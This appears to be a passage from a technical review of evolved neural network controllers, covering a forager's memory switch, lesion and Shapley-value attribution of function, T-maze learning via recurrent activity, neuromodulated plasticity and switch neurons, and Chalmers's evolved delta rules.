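Aharonov-Barki and colleagues reduced the mechanism to a model with two parameters. Eating always silences the neuron. In each later step, a silent neuron becomes active again with probability *p* if the agent senses a wall and with probability *q* if it does not. In the best evolved agent, *p* was 0.51 and *q* was 0.08. Away from walls, the neuron would stay silent for 12.5 steps on average (1/0.08), and would have a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of still being silent after 10 steps. If the agent constantly sensed a wall, the average would be about two steps.

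The researchers report that a wall ends the grazing but do not explain the benefit, and it is not obvious why it should. Walls are not a sign that the agent has left the food zone, since 19 of the 116 cells along the walls (16%) belong to the zone, compared with 11% of all cells in the arena.

### How close to optimal is it?

To find out whether the evolved values of *p* and *q* were good, the researchers disconnected the command neuron from its inputs and let the model set its activity. The rest of the network worked as before. They then measured the fitness of pairs of values between 0 and 1. The best pair was *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, with a fitness of 0.39. The evolved values lay on the same high ridge of the fitness surface, so the researchers describe them as near optimal.

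This is good evidence that evolution tuned the length of the memory. But the test covers only two parameters of one agent, whose other weights had evolved together with its own command neuron. The real neuron also did better than the best version of the model, with a fitness of 0.42, so the model's optimum is not the optimum for the task. The researchers attribute the difference in fitness to variations in the switching probabilities that the model leaves out.

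The memory also depends on the poison, which is another sign of tuning. When the researchers removed all the poison from the arena, fitness fell by 10%. Much of the noise that restarts the neuron comes from the resources that the agent passes, so with fewer of them the neuron's activity no longer rises steadily after a meal. A designer would probably have used a timer, which would work just as well without poison.

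### The circuit in one agent

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues worked out the wiring of one agent with no position sensor and an unusually simple network. Its sensors connect directly to the motor neurons, which also connect to one another. The command neuron, when active, adds a fixed amount to the input of each motor neuron, and it adds nothing when silent.

In an example with invented numbers, a motor neuron turns the agent left if its total input is above 0. A resource at the front left contributes +1, the constant input is −0.5, and the connection from the command neuron has a weight of −1. When the command neuron is silent, the total is 0.5 and the agent turns to inspect the resource. When it is active, the total falls to −0.5 and the agent goes straight on. The command neuron thus switches the agent between grazing and exploring while the sensors, motors and weights stay the same.

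The agents' ability to tell food from poison relies on direct connections from sensors to motor neurons, not on the switch. This ability evolves early and survives any manipulation of the interneurons.

The preprint and the later text differ on what the other interneurons do. In the preprint, clamping any one of them to its average activity did no significant harm, but the researchers warn that a constant input could not replace them all, because their combined activity drives the memory. The later text says that clamping all the others to their averages did no significant harm and that they "merely set the bias" of other neurons. The bar chart in both versions shows the effect of clamping one neuron at a time, so it cannot show which account is right.

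The later claim is plausible, because noise can also reach the command neuron from the sensors and the motor neurons. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin report in *Who Does What?* that in agents with limited sensors, the command neuron relied on feedback from the motor neurons. This feedback would also explain how eating can silence the command neuron when no sensor detects that the agent has eaten. The motor neuron for eating is active at that moment, and it connects to every interneuron.

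### Comparison with a program and a trained agent

The researchers compared the evolved agents with two alternatives. One was a program they wrote themselves, which made the agent eat any food it stepped on, head for the food zone when outside it, and inspect resources at its sides only when inside. To find the corner from outside the zone, the version for agents with a position sensor turned right at a wall if the agent's east–west coordinate was larger than its north–south coordinate, and left otherwise. For example, an agent at the eastern wall turns south, and when it reaches the southern wall it turns west, towards the food. The program doesn't need the agent's direction as an input, because the wall in front of the agent implies it.

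The other alternative was SARSA, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. The researchers trained it for up to ten million iterations.

The evolved agents roughly matched or outscored the better alternative in all four versions of the task. Their lead was largest without a position sensor. But the SARSA learner, like the program, had no memory, so this comparison also shows the value of memory rather than an advantage of evolution itself.

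The amount of experience may also have differed. Evolution tested 100 agents for 150 steps each in every generation, for a total of 150 to 450 million steps over 10,000 to 30,000 generations. If one SARSA iteration was one step, evolution used at least 15 times as much experience.

A fairer comparison would use a designed agent that inspects resources for a fixed number of steps after each meal, which takes one counter and a few lines of code. The two-parameter model gives a rough idea of how well such an agent might do. It replaced the evolved memory with a hand-written rule, and fitness fell by only 7%. However, the model ran inside an evolved network, so the researchers did not intend it as a competitor. To test the contribution of evolution itself, one could also give the reinforcement learner a recurrent network, or evolve networks without loops and see whether they still outperform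 it.

Evolution produced the memory even though the fitness score rewarded only eating and the researchers had neither built in a switch nor reserved a neuron for one.

### From single neurons to combinations

Clamping one neuron at a time worked for this agent because no other neuron could do the command neuron's job. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) proposed functional contribution analysis for networks with redundant neurons, such as the toy robot's network with two identical hidden neurons. The method calculates each neuron's contribution from many combinations of lesions.

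The group's earlier algorithm, described in *Who Does What?*, is one way to do the calculation. It predicts performance as *f*(*c*₁*m*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*m*ₙ), where *c*ᵢ is the contribution of neuron *i*, *m*ᵢ is 1 if the neuron is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and *f* is a curve that never falls. The algorithm starts with random contributions and fits the curve to the measured performances. It then keeps the curve fixed, adjusts the contributions to reduce the error, and repeats both steps until the error stops shrinking.

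Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tried this on three evolved foragers. The command neuron contributed a lot in all of them. Feedback from the motor neurons to the rest of the network also contributed a lot in the two agents whose memory depended on it, but almost nothing in the third, which had a position sensor. For 100 new combinations of lesions, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was at least 0.99 in each agent.

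However, different sets of contributions can predict performance equally well. Suppose an agent performs perfectly if at least one of two neurons is intact and fails if both are gone. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 predict this without error if *f* is 0 at 0 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and so do 0.3 and 0.7 if *f* is 0 at 0 and 1 from 0.3 upwards. The data cannot show which neuron matters more, and the algorithm may stop at an arbitrary answer.

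### Dividing the credit fairly

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, solved this problem with multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The method divides credit for a network's performance among its neurons, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

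Let *v*(*S*) be the performance when only the neurons in the set *S* are intact. Imagine restoring a fully lesioned network one neuron at a time, in some order *R*, and let *S*ᵢ(*R*) be the set of neurons that come before neuron *i* in that order. With *n* neurons there are *n*! possible orders, and the contribution of neuron *i* is its average effect over all of them:

γᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ_R [*v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*) ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*))]

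For the two interchangeable neurons, A and B, the performance is 0 if both are gone and 1 otherwise. A single lesion of either neuron costs nothing, so both would look useless. The formula considers two orders:

| Order of restoring | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The contributions add up to the performance of the intact network, here 1, as they do whenever the fully lesioned network scores 0. Equivalent neurons always get equal shares, and a neuron that never affects performance gets nothing. Together with a rule for adding up several tasks, these conditions allow only one way of dividing the credit. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, give this uniqueness as a reason to prefer the formula to methods that minimise prediction error.

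If we add an indispensable neuron C, the agent performs only if C and at least one of A and B are intact. C makes the difference in the four of the six possible orders where it doesn't come first, so its contribution is 2/3. A makes the difference only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A, so each contributes 1/6. A and B still back each other up, but their contributions have dropped from 1/2 to 1/6 because a neuron's contribution also depends on the rest of the network.

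The exact calculation requires measuring performance under every combination of lesions. A network with 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but one with 100 connections has about 10³⁰. Researchers therefore test a sample and estimate the rest. Kaufman and colleagues did this for the worm *C. elegans*, using results for 31 combinations from published experiments to predict performance under all 256 combinations of lesions to eight pairs of sensory neurons. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to evolved foragers with up to 100 elements.

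### Results on evolved agents

Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, made the foraging task harder by requiring the agent to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps, from one to six, before it could eat. The longer the wait, the more evenly the contributions were spread over the 10 neurons of the successful networks. The waiting time was the only difference between the tasks, so the researchers attribute the spread to counting. A task that needs more memory can produce a network without a dominant neuron.

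Saggie-Wexler and colleagues lesioned a neuron by making it fire at random, at the same average rate, instead of silencing it. In the original foragers, silencing the command neuron would be misleading because it would put the agent into grazing mode. The experimenter would then measure the effect of constant grazing rather than the effect of losing the switch.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used NEAT to evolve a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It played weakly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for people. When they removed one element at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet removing all of neuron 0, including that connection, did almost no harm.

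Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One input excites it, and a negative connection to itself limits its activity. Without this loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that the player freezes. If the exciting input is also removed, the loop is no longer needed. In a simplified version, performance is 0 when the input is intact but the loop is removed, and 1 in the other three cases.

| Order of restoring | Gain from loop | Gain from exciting input |
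|---|---|---|
| Loop, then input | 0 | 0 |
| Input, then loop | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +½ | −½ |

The contributions that Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated for the full network had the same signs. The loop is useful only because it cancels the effect of a harmful input, so a designer could have left out both connections.

### What a contribution leaves unexplained

Fakhar and Hilgetag's explanation fits the two connections, but it doesn't explain why neuron 0 also ranked first among the neurons. Removing it from the intact network had little effect, so its high contribution must come from networks that had already lost other neurons. For any network, the formula places each neuron equally often at every position in the order, so about half of the comparisons involve networks missing at least half of their neurons. Such networks may work very differently from the intact one, or not at all.

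A neuron's contribution also does not show how the neuron works. In *Who Does What?*, the command neuron's contribution was high in all three foragers, whether the neuron responded to position or to recent meals. Researchers had to clamp the neuron, record its activity and change the arena to learn that the agent explores when the neuron is active, that eating silences the neuron, and that moving the food would ruin one agent's foraging but hardly affect another's. Lesions have further limits, which are easiest to see in a system whose design is already known, such as a microprocessor.

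Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to networks that were not evolved. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, they extended it to calculate a unit's contribution to each part of an output separately, such as each pixel of an image. In a network that generates faces, they grouped units by their contributions and removed the group responsible for teeth. The network then produced smiles with closed lips.

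They also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight "experts", which are subnetworks that process different pieces of text. Testing all combinations of the 256 experts is impossible, so they sampled 1,000 orderings of them, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing one expert in an early layer cut average accuracy on arithmetic, language and geography questions by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer had no significant effect.

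On a set of school maths problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered the accuracy by 14%, from about 65%, while removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero. Since a random order removes half of the experts on average, this suggests that many of the comparisons used to calculate the contributions involved models that could barely do the task. The removal tests still show that the ranking separates important experts from dispensable ones. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that it identifies what each expert contributes but not how, and the parameters that make the early expert so important have not been found.

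## Remembering where the reward is in a maze

In Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' foragers, the memory of a meal usually lasted only a few steps. An agent in a T-maze needs a longer memory. It drives up a corridor to a junction and turns left or right, and only one arm holds the reward. Nothing at the junction shows which one, so the agent has to find the reward by trial and error, return to the same arm on later trips, and switch to the other arm when the reward moves. As in the food task, a program would need to store only one bit, which it would flip after each trip that found no reward.

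### Evolved networks that store the turn in their activity

In 1994, Yamauchi and Beer evolved CTRNNs, the type of network that later solved the food task, to generate and learn short sequences of bits without changing any weights. They compared these sequences to a rat's left and right turns in a maze. Tuci, Harvey and Quinn, in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks*, recount that the pair failed to evolve a single network that let a simulated agent learn. Yamauchi and Beer then evolved separate modules, choosing the division themselves, and gave the agent a hard-wired reinforcement signal.

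*Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* (Blynel, 2003) used single CTRNNs to control a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. The reward signal came from a floor sensor that switched on inside the reward zone, and the network received it like any other input.

In Blynel's first experiment, the robot could only move back and forth along a line. The reward zone stayed at one end for three trials and then moved to the other end for three more. One evolved robot went left by default and found the reward there three times. On the fourth trial it went left again, got no signal, and turned back to the right. On the last two trials it drove right immediately.

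The second experiment used a T-maze. The network had four hidden neurons, two motor neurons, five inputs and 66 connection weights. Each robot went through four sets of five trials, with the reward in each arm for two sets, and the program reset the network's activity between sets. The first trial of a set was long enough to search the whole maze. The other four were half as long, and in those the empty arm contained a poison zone that killed the robot. The score was the number of trials that ended in the reward zone, up to 20. A robot that always turned right at the junction could score at most 12. Six of ten evolutionary runs produced a robot that scored 20. The best robots in the other four runs scored about 16, which is still above 12, so they probably stored something too.

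Blynel recorded the activity of the neurons in one successful robot during its first trial. Three of the four hidden neurons behaved similarly wherever the reward was. The fourth, H2, ended the trial at −1.27 when the reward was on the left and at 2.11 when it was on the right. Blynel then started the robot 51 times with H2 at values from −2.5 to 2.5 and all other neurons at 0. The robot turned left whenever H2 started below −0.3 and right whenever it started above −0.1. A reset sets H2 to 0, which explains why the robot turned right by default.

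The test is good evidence that H2 stores the turn, but it does not show how the reward sets H2. The floor sensor gives the same signal in both arms, yet H2 rose only when the robot found the reward on the right. When the reward was on the left, H2 fell almost steadily for the whole trial, even after the robot reached the reward. The signal's effect must therefore depend on the state of the network when the signal arrives. H2 may work partly as a timer that runs down while the robot searches, so that only an early reward can push it back up. Delaying the robot on its way to a reward on the right would test this. If H2 is a timer, the robot should turn left on the next trip.

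The reward never moved during a set of T-maze trials, so these robots did not have to unlearn anything. In *Exploring the T-Maze*, Blynel and Floreano (2003) extended the work to a double T-maze, which has two junctions in a row and four ends. They also tried the single T-maze on a real robot.

A maze robot can also spread its memory over many neurons. In 2021, researchers evolved a robot to visit the four reward arms of a triple T-maze, preferably without repeating any, so it needed a record of where it had been. Its performance depended on its network's internal dynamics, but not on any one of its three types of sensor (vision, distance and acceleration). The network's activity varied with the robot's route as well as its location.

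### Neurons that control how fast connections change

The second type of solution stores the turn in the weights. In brains, some neurons release chemicals that affect how readily other connections change, a process called neuromodulation. In 2008, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues evolved networks that could use an artificial version of this process (*Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*). The networks could contain standard neurons, which excite or inhibit others, and modulatory neurons, which only affect learning.

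Each neuron *i* adds up its inputs from standard neurons to get its ordinary activation, and its inputs from modulatory neurons to get a separate value, *m*ᵢ. The connection from a standard neuron *j* to neuron *i* then changes by

Δ*w*ⱼᵢ = tanh(*m*ᵢ/2) × η(*Ao*ⱼ*o*ᵢ + *Bo*ⱼ + *Co*ᵢ + *D*)

where *o*ⱼ and *o*ᵢ are the outputs of the sender and receiver. Evolution sets η, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* once for the whole network. The *A* term depends on both neurons, the *B* term only on the sender and the *C* term only on the receiver, while *D* is constant. If the second part of the formula comes to 0.5, the weight changes by 0.23 when *m*ᵢ is 1, by −0.23 when it is −1, and not at all when it is 0. A modulatory neuron can therefore start, stop or reverse learning at its target.

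The agent moved through the maze in discrete steps. One input signalled a junction, and others signalled the home position, the end of an arm and the size of the reward. One arm held a reward of 1.0 and the others 0.2, and the large reward moved about every 50 trips. The agent also had to find its way home. The best possible average total reward was 98.8 over 100 trips in the single maze and 195.2 over 200 trips in the double maze. A trip to a wrong arm earned 0.8 less, so even the best agent would average 1.5 wrong trips in the single maze and 6 in the double maze. In the single maze, it would average half a wrong trip at the start and make one more when the reward moved.

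The researchers ran evolution 50 times for each of three types of network. Networks with plastic connections did far better than those with fixed weights. Modulatory neurons improved scores only slightly in the single maze but considerably in the double maze, where they brought scores close to the maximum.

Blynel, by contrast, reports from earlier comparisons that CTRNNs were easier to evolve for learning-like behaviour than plastic networks. The two results are compatible because the fixed-weight networks differed. A CTRNN neuron with a large time constant can hold a value for a long time by itself. The neurons of Soltoggio and colleagues had no time constants, so a fixed-weight network needed a suitable loop to store anything. Their agents also had to cope with a reward that moved.

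Two tests show that the modulatory neurons had a function. In the first, the researchers stopped adding neurons halfway through a longer run but continued to delete them at random. Modulatory neurons disappeared from networks where they had no effect, but about two per network survived where they could influence learning. In the second, the researchers switched off modulation in finished networks. The agents still drove along corridors and turned at junctions, but most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the reward was.

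### How a reward reaches the right connection

Soltoggio and colleagues left tracing the reward signal through their maze networks to future work. However, Soltoggio (2008), in *Evolutionary and Computational Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity*, published the signed weights of a network that evolved for a similar problem. A simulated bee flies over blue and yellow flowers. One colour holds more nectar, and which colour that is sometimes changes. The bee stays on course when the network's output is high and turns in a new random direction when it is low. If the yellow input has a stronger connection to the output than the blue input does, the bee tends to land on yellow.

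This network has one output neuron and one modulatory neuron. When the bee lands on a yellow flower, the landing and yellow inputs are both 1. The modulatory neuron then receives 1.95 from the landing input and 0.60 from the yellow input, minus 0.3 times the reward. The output neuron receives 9.56 from the landing input and 0.30 from the yellow input, minus 14.66 times the reward.

| | Reward of 0.8 | Reward of 0.3 |
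|---|---|---|
| Total input to modulatory neuron | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| Total input to output neuron | −1.87 | 5.46 |
| Connection from yellow to output | Strengthens | Weakens |

The last row follows from the evolved rule, in which *A* is −0.79, *B* and *C* are 0, and *D* is close to 0. Because *A* is negative, the connection grows when the yellow input is active and the output is negative. Landing switches learning on, and the reward sets its direction through the output neuron. The reward's direct effect on the modulatory neuron is tiny. Soltoggio found similar signs in about 75% of the solutions, where landing excited both types of neuron and reward inhibited them.

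At these starting weights, a reward counts as good if it is above about 0.67. But good rewards also strengthen the connection from the landing input to the output, and poor ones weaken it, so the dividing line should move towards the rewards the bee has been getting. This would help to explain a result that surprised Soltoggio. In a test unlike any during evolution, flowers of both colours held the same amount of nectar when they had any, but one colour was empty more often. The bee learned to prefer the better colour whether the amount was 0.8 or 0.3.

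This method does not carry over directly to the T-maze. The bee still sees the flower's colour when the reward arrives, whereas the maze agent gets its reward after it has left the junction. The junction input is then 0, so the *A* and *B* terms, which both contain the sender's output, cannot change the connection that decides the turn, though the *C* term still can.

Experiments without modulatory neurons fit this explanation. Soltoggio, in *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning*, tested all seven combinations of *A*, *B* and *C* in the single T-maze. The three without *C* failed, and the four with *C* succeeded, although *C* alone had some difficulty when the agent also had to return home. The successful networks were remarkably small. With *B* and *C*, the networks for the maze with a return trip averaged 1.1 neurons and 2.2 connections. (The paper's example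 network lists only *A* and *B*, which contradicts these results and is probably a misprint.)

One evolved network that Soltoggio and colleagues show for the double maze has two modulatory neurons, one hidden standard neuron and an output neuron. It has no loops, so its memory must be in its weights. Its rule uses only the *C* term, with a combined strength of about 36. At full modulation, an output of 0.3 would change a weight by nearly 11, and weights can only range from −10 to 10. If learning were always on at this rate, ordinary driving would probably soon overwrite the memory, so the modulatory neurons plausibly protect the memory as well as update it.

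### A neuron designed to switch

Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2015), in *Behavioral Plasticity Through the Modulation of Switch Neurons*, designed a network by hand for the maze tasks of Soltoggio and colleagues. Its central component is a switch neuron, which passes on the signal from one incoming connection and blocks the rest. An internal value between 0 and 1 determines which connection it uses. This range has *n* equal intervals, one for each connection, and the value starts in the middle of the first. A modulatory signal of +1 adds 1/*n* to the value, which selects the next connection. If the value reaches 1 or more, the neuron drops the whole-number part and returns to the first connection.

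In the single T-maze without a return trip, the junction input reaches the switch neuron through two connections, one with weight +5 (turn right) and one with weight −5 (turn left). A small circuit subtracts 1 from the reward at the end of an arm and multiplies the result by −1.25. The large reward of 1.0 gives a signal of 0, and the small reward of 0.2 gives a signal of +1. If the right turn comes first and the reward moves after trips 1 and 3, the following happens:

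| Trip | Large reward | Value before | Turn | Reward received | Signal | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.25 | Right | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Left | 0.25 | Right | 0.2 | +1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Left | 0.75 | Left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Right | 0.75 | Left | 0.2 | +1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Right | 0.25 | Right | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent makes one wrong trip each time, which is the minimum. Unlike Togelius's robot, it can switch back as often as necessary.

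For the double maze, Vassiliades and Christodoulou gave each junction its own switch neuron and a detector neuron that responds only at that junction. Another neuron counts the signals to one switch and makes the other switch move too after every second signal. As a result, an agent that keeps failing tries right–right, right–left, left–right and left–left, then starts again. In the test they report, the reward moved every 20 trips to the end that the agent would try last, so the agent made three wrong trips each time. It would make two on average if the reward moved to one of the other ends at random.

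This precision depends on the designers' knowledge of the task. The factor −1.25 works because the small reward is exactly 0.2. If that reward were 0.5, a failure would add only 0.31 to the value. The first failure would raise the value from 0.25 to 0.56 and switch the turn. After the next reversal, though, a failure would raise it only to 0.87, and the agent would repeat its mistake once. The detectors also need to cover the longest corridor, and the network ran without noise. Vassiliades and Christodoulou acknowledge that the network relies on precise modulatory signals.

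### How the three solutions compare

| | Parts | Wrong trips after the reward moves | More arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blynel's CTRNN | 6 neurons and 66 weights in the single maze | Not tested in the T-maze; one wrong approach in the example on a line | Blynel and Floreano evolved CTRNNs for the double maze |
| Soltoggio and colleagues' modulatory networks | 4 neurons in a double-maze example | Close to the minimum in the double maze | Considerable advantage over plain plastic networks in the double maze |
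| Vassiliades and Christodoulou's switch network | One switch neuron, an output neuron and a reward circuit in the single maze | One in the single maze, up to three in the double | One more detector and switch per junction, with a design for the triple maze |

The networks' part counts are not directly comparable. Blynel's six neurons also had to steer two wheels using distance sensors, while the other agents moved in discrete steps and had an input that signalled each junction. The switch neuron also does more than an ordinary neuron, because it has a built-in memory and a built-in rule for moving to the next connection. In the single maze, Soltoggio's evolved networks with one neuron and two or three connections are smaller than the designed network, even though some of them also had to find the way home.

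The designed network is clearly easier to extend to larger mazes. Its designers could see how to add a junction, whereas Soltoggio and colleagues ran a new evolutionary search for the double maze and found no common wiring among the successful networks. With either kind of network, the agent still has to search for a reward that has moved. Each junction doubles the number of ends, so an agent in a triple maze may make seven wrong trips before finding it.

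The reward also has different roles in the designed and evolved networks. The designers connected it to the switch through the modulatory signal, so failure triggers a change. In the evolved bee network, landing triggers the change and the reward determines its direction. This arrangement, which no one had to think of in advance, doesn't need a fixed value for a good reward.

### Why evolution often settles on a habit

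In Soltoggio and colleagues' mazes, an agent that makes the same turns on every trip collects an average of 60 in the single maze and 80 in the double maze, provided it never crashes or gets lost on the way home. An agent that chooses its turns at random does no better. Exploration therefore doesn't improve the score until the agent can also store what it finds and act on it. Repeating the same turns requires neither ability, and any mutation that makes this habit more reliable raises the score immediately.

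Blynel saw this on the line, where robots scored on time spent in the reward zone evolved to visit only one end. Blynel then subtracted the difference between the times at the two ends from the score, making it twice the smaller of the two times. A robot that visited only one end now scored zero, and robots that used both ends evolved within about 40 generations. In the T-maze, the poison and the short trials served the same purpose.

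Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003), in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, returned to the problem that Yamauchi and Beer had failed to solve. They showed that a single fixed-weight network could combine learned and unlearned behaviour without hand-designed modules or an external reinforcement signal. Their robot had to approach a light in some environments and avoid it in others, depending on where the reward zone was. According to Blynel, this required a very complex, task-specific fitness score. Blynel suspected that the search was hard because the robot had to respond to the same sensor in two opposite ways.

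Making one option right more often, as Togelius did following their example, helps select for networks that respond to the light at all. However, it also rewards networks that choose that option out of habit. Such a bias can help as a first step, but learning must then earn a higher score than the habit does.

Soltoggio and Jones (2009), in *Novelty of Behaviour as a Basis for the Neuro-evolution*, tested whether varied behaviour could be that first step. They evolved agents without a reward sensor in a double maze, under two scoring schemes. In the first, reaching any end without crashing earned 0.2. In the second, each visit halved the bonus at that end, and the bonus recovered while the agent went elsewhere. Over 200 trips, the second scheme would give about 20 to an agent that always visited the same end, about 30 to one that alternated between two ends, and about 37.5 to one that cycled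 through all four. All three would earn 40 under the first scheme.

The researchers then introduced a large reward that moved about every 50 trips, and gave all the agents a reward sensor. Agents from the second scheme evolved significantly faster to use the reward, although neither group had responded to rewards before. Soltoggio and Jones conclude that learning evolves more easily where varied behaviour is useful in itself and carries little risk.

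The experiment is stronger evidence for the practical advice than for the explanation. An agent that cycles through the ends must already store its last choice, unless it relies on the noise in its network, so the second group may have started with an advantage in memory as well as in exploration. Starting another group from agents that turn at random and store nothing would separate the two effects.

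Vassiliades and Christodoulou mention a more radical remedy, which Risi, Hughes and Stanley pursued in 2010. It changes the evolutionary algorithm to search for behaviour it has not produced before. A habit then loses its advantage once the population has found it, however well it scores.

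## Evolved learning rules compared with rules written by people

Evolution chose the wiring and starting weights of Soltoggio's bee network as well as the coefficients of its learning rule. If evolution searches only for the rule, it produces a formula that readers can compare term by term with formulas people have written for the same job. David Chalmers ran one of the first experiments of this kind, described in *The Evolution of Learning* (1990).

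### The delta rule as a genome

Chalmers used the simplest networks that can learn anything useful. Their inputs connect directly to one output neuron, whose activity lies between 0 and 1. After each example, the network receives the correct output and not just a reward. People already had a good rule for this situation, the delta rule:

Δ*w* = η*a*(*t* − *o*)

Here *w* is the weight, *a* is the activity of the input, *o* is the output, *t* is the correct output (the target) and η is the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to the error, and only if its input was active.

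The genome encoded a more general formula, made up of the four quantities available at a connection and their six pairwise products:

Δ*w* = *k*₀(*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*)

It had 35 bits. Five of them set *k*₀ to 0 or to plus or minus a power of two from 1/256 to 64. Three bits set each of the other coefficients to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

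Multiplied out, the delta rule is η*at* − η*ao*. A genome therefore encodes it if

- *k*₈ and *k*₉ have the same size and opposite signs, and neither is zero
- *k*₀ and *k*₉ have the same sign, so that the output moves towards the target
- the other eight coefficients are zero.

For example, *k*₀ = 4, *k*₈ = −2 and *k*₉ = 2 give 4(−2*ao* + 2*at*), or 8*a*(*t* − *o*). Changing *k*₀ to −4 would make the same network get worse with every example.

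Suppose a network with two inputs and a bias uses the rule with a learning rate of 4. The first input is on, the second is off, and the target is 0. The active weights add up to 0.4, which gives an output of 0.60 and an error of −0.60.

| Connection from | Activity | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 0.3 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
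| Bias | 1 | 0.1 | −2.4 | −2.3 |

The same example now produces an output of 0.01. If it comes up again, the active weights change by only about −0.05.

### Ten runs and two delta rules

Chalmers prepared 30 tasks, each with two to seven inputs. One task was to report whether the fifth input was on, and another was to recognise a single pattern. All 30 tasks were linearly separable, meaning a network without hidden neurons can solve them.

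Each run used 20 of the tasks. To score a rule, the program created a network with random weights for each task, went through the examples ten times and measured the remaining error. A score of 50% meant that the network had learned nothing, and 100% meant that it made no errors. A population of 40 rules evolved for 1,000 generations, with a 1% chance of mutation for each bit.

The best rules from ten runs scored 92.3% on average. Two were delta rules, and Chalmers estimates that about 20% of all runs with similar settings found one.

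| Best rule | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4*a*(*t* − *o*), the delta rule | 1 | 98.0% |
| *a*(*t* − *o*), the delta rule with a lower rate | 1 | 89.6% |
| 8(*a* − 0.5)(*t* − *o*) | 1 | 98.3% |
| 4(*a* − 0.25)(*t* − *o*) | 1 | 97.6% |
| 0.25(1 + *w* + 4*a*)(*t* − *o*) | 1 | 89.8% |
| 0.25(4*t* − *a* − 2*o* − 2*ao* + 4*at* − 2*ot*) | 3 | 92.9% to 94.3% |
| Two other rules | 2 | 79.2% and 89.8% |

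*Calculated from the coefficients that Chalmers lists.*

Five of the ten rules contain the error, *t* − *o*, as a factor, so they stop changing the weights once the output is correct. The highest-scoring rule is the delta rule with "off" inputs counted as −1 instead of 0, so it changes their weights by the same amount as those of active inputs, but in the opposite direction.

The most common result was a different rule, which three runs produced independently. When an input is active, this rule raises the weight by 1.75 if the output is 0 but should be 1, and lowers it by 1.25 if the output is 1 but should be 0. This corrects errors, but the rule also shifts the weight by 0.25 when the output is already right, so the weights never settle. It still outscored the slower of the two delta rules, which suggests that a good learning rate mattered as much as the right formula.

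### How much of the delta rule was built in?

Chalmers admits that he deliberately used a formula that could express the delta rule, and that a critic could object to this use of prior knowledge. The choice of network also helped, since people already knew that a simple learning rule worked well for it.

The encoding can be used to estimate how much selection contributed. A random genome has a one in four chance of setting any given coefficient to zero. About one random genome in 1.5 million meets the conditions on all the coefficients and so encodes the delta rule at some learning rate. A run tests at most 40,000 genomes, so blind sampling would find the rule in fewer than 3% of runs, whereas evolution found it in about 20%. But if Chalmers had added the four possible triple products, such as *wao*, the rule would have been 256 times rarer among random genomes. Without the *ao* or *at* term,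 evolution could not have found it.

Different building blocks lead to different rules. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) recount in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* that Baxter evolved rules in 1992 for networks whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1. Every successful run produced the Hebbian rule.

Evolving a general rule also required a varied set of tasks. When Chalmers used a single task per run, the best rules averaged 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones. With about ten tasks, the gap almost disappeared, and with 20, the scores were 92.3% on the tasks used in evolution and 91.9% on new ones. The rules were general only across linearly separable tasks. Chalmers notes that evolving backpropagation, which extends the delta rule to networks with hidden neurons, would need either a highly complex genome or one designed to allow it.

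### Why evolved bees avoid risk

Niv and colleagues evolved learning rules for networks that receive a reward instead of the correct answer. Their simulated bee, a forerunner of Soltoggio's, also chooses between blue and yellow flowers and lands 100 times in its life. One colour always holds 0.7 µl of nectar. The other holds 1 µl in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colours swap roles once, at some point in the middle half of the bee's life.

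The genome's 28 genes set the wiring, the starting weights and the coefficients of the learning rule. This is the same basic rule as in Soltoggio's networks, η(*Axy* + *Bx* + *Cy* + *D*), where *x* is the sending neuron's activity and *y* is the receiving neuron's. Bees that learned from reward evolved in five of ten runs. All five runs produced the same wiring, in which the weights of the two colour inputs change only when the bee lands.

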